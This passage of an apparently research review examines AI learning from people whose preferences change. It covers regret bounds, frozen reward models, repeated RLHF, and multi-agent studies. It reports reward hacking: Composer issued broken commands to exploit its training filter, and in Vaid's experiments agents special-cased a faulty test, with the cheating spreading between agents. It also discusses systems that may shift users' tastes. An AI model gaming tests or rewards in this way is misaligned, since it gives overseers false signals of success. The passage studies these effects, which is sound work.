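$$T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\; 1/4\}}$$

With 10,000 episodes and $\alpha = 1/2$, the person may change by about 0.01 per episode, or 100 in total, which is enough to reverse their behaviour completely 50 times. The assistant should look back about 14 episodes, and its average regret is around 0.14, ignoring constants. Halving that regret would require about 25 times as many episodes, with the person changing five times more slowly in each. Someone who keeps changing by 1% a day for as long as the collaboration lasts doesn't meet the condition.

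Radanovic and colleagues prove that if the rate of change doesn't shrink ($\alpha = 0$), an efficient algorithm with vanishing average regret would also solve a version of *learning parity with noise*. In that problem, the learner must find which hidden subset of bits determines an odd-or-even answer when some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem.

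Low regret here doesn't account for how the person might have responded to a better assistant. Radanovic and colleagues relate low regret to the best joint result through a condition called *smoothness*. Roughly, the assistant's half of the best joint plan must still have some value when the person does their own half badly. The filing example doesn't meet this condition, so an assistant could have no regret there and still keep the pair on the worse convention.

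### Waiting for the other side to settle

Another approach is *two-timescale learning*, in which one side changes slowly enough for the other to settle before the next change. *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for a leader who knows nothing about the followers' goals or options.

In each round, the leader announces a strategy and holds it fixed for $K$ steps while the followers adapt. It then does the same with a second strategy, a small step from the first in a random direction. The difference between the leader's two results shows whether the change helped once the followers had responded, and the leader adjusts its strategy accordingly. In simulations on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, the researchers used this method to set tolls without knowing where drivers were travelling from or to.

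If the leader doesn't wait long enough, it is left with an error that further rounds can't remove. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the followers' remaining adjustment is left after each step. For a leader with $d$ quantities to set over $T$ rounds, the guarantee asks for

$$K \ge \frac{\tfrac12 \ln T + 2\ln d}{|\ln \rho|}$$

With ten tolls, 10,000 rounds and drivers who close a tenth of the gap each day, the planner would have to wait 88 days for each strategy. Since each round tries two strategies, one update would take about half a year. The formula gives a sufficient wait, so shorter waits may work in practice, but an assistant that updates every night waits far less than 88 days.

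The proof also requires the followers' settled response to change smoothly with the leader's strategy. In the filing example, that response jumps at the 37.5% threshold, and trials below that threshold only lower the reward, so this method would never find the better convention.

People may not settle on an exact best response. Li and Han (2023), in *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower*, assume only that the follower's response is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If the leader's problem has a single, well-defined optimum, the leader's strategy quickly approaches a region around it, and the region grows with $\varepsilon$.

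The distance $\delta$ between the leader's trial strategies also affects the error. The error from the person's inconsistency is proportional to $\varepsilon/\delta$, because inconsistency can hide the response to a small change. The error from treating a curved response as straight grows with $\delta$. An assistant working with an inconsistent person should therefore try larger changes, though the person may find these more disruptive. Li and Han tested their method only on simple simulated problems.

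### Partners nobody can learn efficiently

If nothing limits how a partner changes, learning can take an impractical amount of data. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) construct games with $H$ steps per episode in which the opponent randomly picks one of $H$ fixed policies for each episode. The learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy it picked. In the worst case, the learner needs about $2^H$ episodes (about a billion for 30 steps) to compete with even the best fixed policy of a simple kind.

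The opponent's hidden choice works like a hidden fact about the world. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for an opponent that never changes its policy but reacts to the whole history of the episode. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can keep its regret against the same simple policies growing only as the square root of the number of episodes. But the computation can still be intractable, which is consistent with Radanovic and colleagues' result.

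*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) uses a stricter measure, *policy regret*. It compares the learner with the best policy it could have used throughout, accounting for how the partner would have responded to that policy. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of the learner's actions, and $H$ the number of steps per episode.

| How the partner responds | Policy regret after $T$ episodes, in the worst case |
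|---|---|
| Remembers everything | Grows in proportion to $T$ |
| Short memory, but the way it responds may change | At least about $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ |
| Short memory and a fixed way of responding | At least about $T$ or $A^{HS}$, whichever is smaller |
| As above, and responds similarly to similar policies | At most about $\sqrt{T}$, times a polynomial in the size of the game |

A partner with unlimited memory can judge the learner forever by its first episode, so the learner can't recover from a bad start. Even if the partner has a short memory and a fixed way of responding, the learner may still have to try every policy separately. With two actions, five states and five steps, there are about 34 million policies. The last condition helps because the learner can then use the response to one policy to learn something about similar ones.

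These are worst cases, and people are unlikely to behave like combination locks. But someone who stops trusting an assistant after one serious mistake partly resembles the case in the first row, and no choice of discount will solve that problem.

### Following people where the system has pushed them

All the positive results require change that is slow, limited in total, or predictable in form. Most also assume that the learner doesn't affect how preferences change. The regret bounds in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, for example, require this assumption. Son and colleagues train on a finished dataset, so their model can't have influenced the people in it.

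Once a system influences the people it learns from, accurately tracking their preferences is no longer evidence that it serves them well. Suppose a music app's recommendations lower a listener's taste for jazz by one percentage point a week, from 60% to 10% over 50 weeks. The app updates its estimate every week and is never off by more than one point. The total variation is small, the drift is steady and the dynamic regret is close to zero. The app's data would look the same if the listener had lost interest in jazz without the app's influence.

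Dynamic regret can't distinguish these cases because it scores each choice by the person's preferences at that moment, as Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward does. Son and colleagues describe their objective as closer to privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the ones that matter. They also compare it to initial reward, because the model stays fixed once deployed while its users may keep changing. Under either description, someone has to decide that the latest preferences are the right ones to learn.

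Discounting also removes evidence that someone could use to question that decision. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a week, the listener's choices from the first week have about 0.5% of their original weight after 50 weeks. A developer can train on recent data and still keep the old records, including what the app recommended each week. The developer can then check how much people's preferences have changed, and whether they changed differently for people who saw different recommendations.

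## How far does the problem reach in today's AI systems?

Much of the evidence about co-learning comes from proofs and simulations, and researchers disagree about how much co-learning matters for the systems companies build now. Trivedi and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal because mainstream AI development ignores how everyone else will react to a new system. The main reply is that developers already keep such reactions out of training by freezing the reward model before they train against it.

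### Training against a world that doesn't react

Trivedi and colleagues find that developers currently make three assumptions: that the world produces data independently of what the system does, that deployment will resemble training, and that the system is a lone optimiser, with other agents as objects to predict rather than parties who respond strategically. Developers make these assumptions at every stage of building a language model. They pretrain it on a fixed body of text, tune it against a frozen reward model, and measure progress on benchmarks that stay the same whatever the model does.

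The resulting error is the *train-test-deploy gap*:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's performance if everyone else behaves as they did in the historical data, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its performance after they respond to the policy.

Trivedi and colleagues describe three ways in which others respond. People change their habits. Autocomplete suggestions, for example, lead writers to use less varied words, and later systems may train on what they write. Institutions change their rules, as when universities revised honour codes after plagiarism detectors arrived. Algorithms adapt to one another. Devices that respond automatically to cheap electricity can all switch on together, push the price up, and then all switch off.

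The cases leave little doubt that people and other agents adapt, but most of them concern skills, rules or prices. The autocomplete case is one of the few in which a system learns from choices it has influenced.

### When a reaction makes optimisation backfire

Trivedi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that optimisation among adaptive agents is *self-undermining*. Write $w$ for the policy's parameters. The policy is self-undermining at $w$ if the change that most improves training performance makes deployment performance worse:

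$$\nabla_w J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_w J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

Their proof splits the effect of a small change in $w$ into two parts:

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{dw} = \left.\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial w}\right|_{\pi^{-i}} + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi^j}\,\frac{d\pi^j}{dw}$$

The first part is the gain if nobody reacts, and the second is the effect of everyone's reactions. If the reactions cause a loss larger than the gain, the total is negative.

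The proof assumes the harm, though, because one of its conditions is that other agents' adaptations reduce the deployed system's performance. Suppose a restaurant-booking agent learns from past data that each extra speculative reservation gains its users 0.5 of a seat on average, and restaurants respond by overbooking. If overbooking takes away 0.2 of a seat per extra reservation, users still gain 0.3. The agent's optimisation leaves them worse off only if the loss exceeds 0.5. If the agent instead learned to cancel unwanted tables early, restaurants might respond by offering it more tables, which would add to its users' gain.

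Other people's and systems' adaptation therefore makes optimisation undermine itself only if their reactions reduce the system's performance by more than optimisation improved it. This seems plausible for a search engine, whose ranking rules spammers study and exploit. It is doubtful for some of the cases that Trivedi and colleagues offer. They count the weaker mental maps of habitual GPS users as a sign of self-undermining. But a driver who can't find the way alone is, if anything, more likely to follow the GPS. The driver is harmed, while the system's performance may even improve. The same is true of their radiology example if the system is scored by how often doctors confirm its suggestions.

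This second kind of case is at least as worrying for value learning. An assistant can score well on its own measure while the people it learns from come to depend on it, and the score would give the developer no reason to look for a problem.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider whether a more capable system could simply predict how others will react. They object that predictions change the behaviour they describe, and that steering people by prediction would bypass their right to contest decisions. The first objection is too strong as a general rule, because the music app's stable forecast was right on average even though listeners responded to it. It is more convincing as a point about data, since records from before deployment don't show how people will respond to a system they have never encountered. The second objection applies even if the predictions are accurate.

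### The case for a frozen reward model

A developer could accept all this about deployment but still deny that it affects how a reward function is learned. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, fitted its reward model to 82,000 preference pairs, and nothing the language model does during its training run can change those pairs. The target is therefore stationary during that run, and the difficulties of games with several learners don't arise.

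A frozen reward can also stay accurate while the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training language models against a frozen scoring model and then checking how well that model still separated correct from incorrect answers. Over 310 training steps, its accuracy showed no significant trend in any healthy run. The one significant decline came in a run where the policy exploited the scoring model's length bias.

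The rest of the reply concerns people. Developers can train labellers before recording their judgements, which keeps much of the early learning that misleads an observer out of the data. The follow-up by Kirk and colleagues suggests that most people's broad wishes for AI last for many months. A training run may last only days or weeks. If preferences change, the developer can collect new labels and train again.

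Trivedi and colleagues list the frozen reward model among the faults of current practice, but freezing does protect a single training run from feedback. The problem comes after training, when the finished system pursues preferences recorded before anyone had used it.

### What happens between rounds

The defence is weaker across several rounds. Freezing the reward model within each round helps the policy approach the best one for that reward model, but leaves open whether the sequence of reward models settles, and on what. In the earlier example of ever-longer answers, the reward model was fixed within each round, and the process still ended badly.

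The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production RLHF is rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed to increase user engagement. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal by choosing the more engaging of two responses, often in conversations taken from real traffic. Smaller models predicted user behavior, and two of them helped the developers select training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up.

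Training annotators doesn't keep the rest of such a process constant. Nie and colleagues changed some of the questions they asked annotators as new features and failures appeared. The conversations the annotators judged also came from users who had talked to earlier versions, so a change in users' habits could affect the next reward model even if the annotators never changed.

Seven of the eight models that Nie and colleagues released after the public launch increased engagement in seven-day randomised tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Repeated retraining can therefore keep improving the score it optimises. But these tests couldn't detect a slow change in what users want. If months of use had changed everyone's taste in conversation, both groups would have changed, and comparing them wouldn't show it.

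Some developers now train models on the responses of live users instead of waiting for a batch of labels. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this lets them release a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomized comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier shortened the cycle to between one and a half and two hours for a model that suggests code as people type. It described this as fast for the industry, so such systems are probably still exceptions.

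With a new version every five hours, someone who takes a month to change how they work could use 144 versions in that time. The slowness of human change is then less reassuring, because each version learns from people who are still adjusting to earlier ones. If each version shifted users' habits by 0.05 percentage points, any single comparison would be unlikely to detect the shift, but over 144 versions it would add up to about seven percentage points.

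Jackson and colleagues found their model exploiting the reward. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with broken commands. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. They corrected both problems, and argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in a simulation. That is reasonable for tricks that annoy users, but live users offer less protection against a change they come to accept, because their acceptance is part of the reward.

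Retraining can still correct a plain mistake or keep up with outside changes. When the system itself has caused the change, the convergence conditions described earlier apply.

### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

A language model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because each action depends on its *context*, which is all the text it has been given so far and may include teammates' work, messages and saved notes. Its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the task and $c$ is the context. This policy is fixed, as tit-for-tat is, but an observer who records only $s$ and $a$ can see the behaviour change when other agents change $c$.

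In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents each got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special-casing the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. All the models had fixed weights, and most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

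Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

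In other experiments, which varied the record itself, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. The weights of gpt-4.1 were the same in both conditions, but an observer who fitted a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ to its submissions would infer that it values cheating 2.3 less than honest work without the accepted cheat and 1.8 more with it.

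Agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned a working method from the record. Vaid's results suggest that both mattered. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which fits the first explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated, which fits the second. Under either explanation, the agents had learned something about the situation, and the change in behaviour doesn't show that they wanted something new.

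Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. After one planted agent cheated, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. The spread depends on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

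The effect could persist beyond the original task, but mostly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

These experiments support Trivedi and colleagues' recommendation that developers evaluate systems alongside others that adapt. Testing agents individually would have missed most of the cheating. But none of the experiments involved training a reward model or updating any weights. If a developer used accepted submissions as examples of good work, the next round of training would include the cheats. Vaid leaves open whether that would have lasting effects.

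### One agent for each user

Vaid's agents all had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, it compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. The table shows results for teams that could communicate. The first two rows give the percentage of the best achievable value, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving another patient unbooked.

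| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Full clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the budget environment, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

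The fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, is the most relevant to learning preferences. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's context before the order went in only 47–67% of the time. When the order went against the request, a system that treated the order as the user's choice would learn a preference the user had explicitly rejected.

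Better procedures closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that stopped an agent from ordering while it had unread messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured 73.1% of the requests, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without the check. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator. The failures therefore reflect both how the teams were organised and the use of a separate agent for each user.

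The study shows that agents acting for different people can produce poor results together. It doesn't test the self-undermining claim, because no agent became a stronger optimiser and then did worse as others responded. It also doesn't test value learning, because the agents were given their users' wishes in words and nobody fitted a reward function to the results.

### Training a reward model while agents adapt

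A few experiments from 2026 do train reward models while several agents learn. The closest, *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026), has five agents gather apples that grow back more slowly when few apples are left nearby. When each agent was rewarded only for the apples it ate, the group stripped the orchard and never recovered. The researchers instead trained a shared reward model on comparisons between whole episodes. The agents learned from its predictions, and the researchers repeatedly updated the model using new episodes of the agents' changed behaviour.

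The agents learned to harvest sustainably under two versions of this method, with no consistent difference in results. Leaving isolated apples uneaten keeps the orchard alive, but only one version's reward model clearly gave a lower reward for eating them. Good group behaviour was therefore not evidence that the reward model had captured the reason for it. The judge in these experiments was a fixed formula, such as the total number of apples eaten, and Caftory and colleagues leave human feedback for later work.

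In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own reward model and its own teacher, either a person or an automatic rule. In benchmark tasks and a simulated phone factory, this method worked about as well as training on the true reward. They also prove that it leads to a Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes that a teacher's preference between two stretches of behaviour doesn't change over time, which rules out preference drift. It also assumes that whatever a teacher approves of is good for the whole team, which rules out conflict between the agents' users.

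In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent fits a reward model to its own rewards while the other agents learn, and uses the model to judge how well the others are doing. An agent that starts cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its model would soon stop estimating accurately what an apple is worth to others. The method therefore keeps up to 2,048 old experiences for retraining, but reusing them would be a poor choice if the rewards themselves had changed.

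Other work adapts the evaluator to a single policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the scoring criteria because fixed criteria stop distinguishing good answers from bad as the policy improves. *ARCO* (2026) trains an evaluator and a policy on the same attempts. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes reward models that evolve with an agent but learn from a scripted teacher instead of a person. In the advertising system of *AdCoEvo* (2026), several agents keep adapting to one another while ads are being delivered, but the models retrained during that process predict business returns, not what people want.

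No 2026 experiment appears to have trained a reward model on human judgements while several agents adapted to one another and to the people judging.
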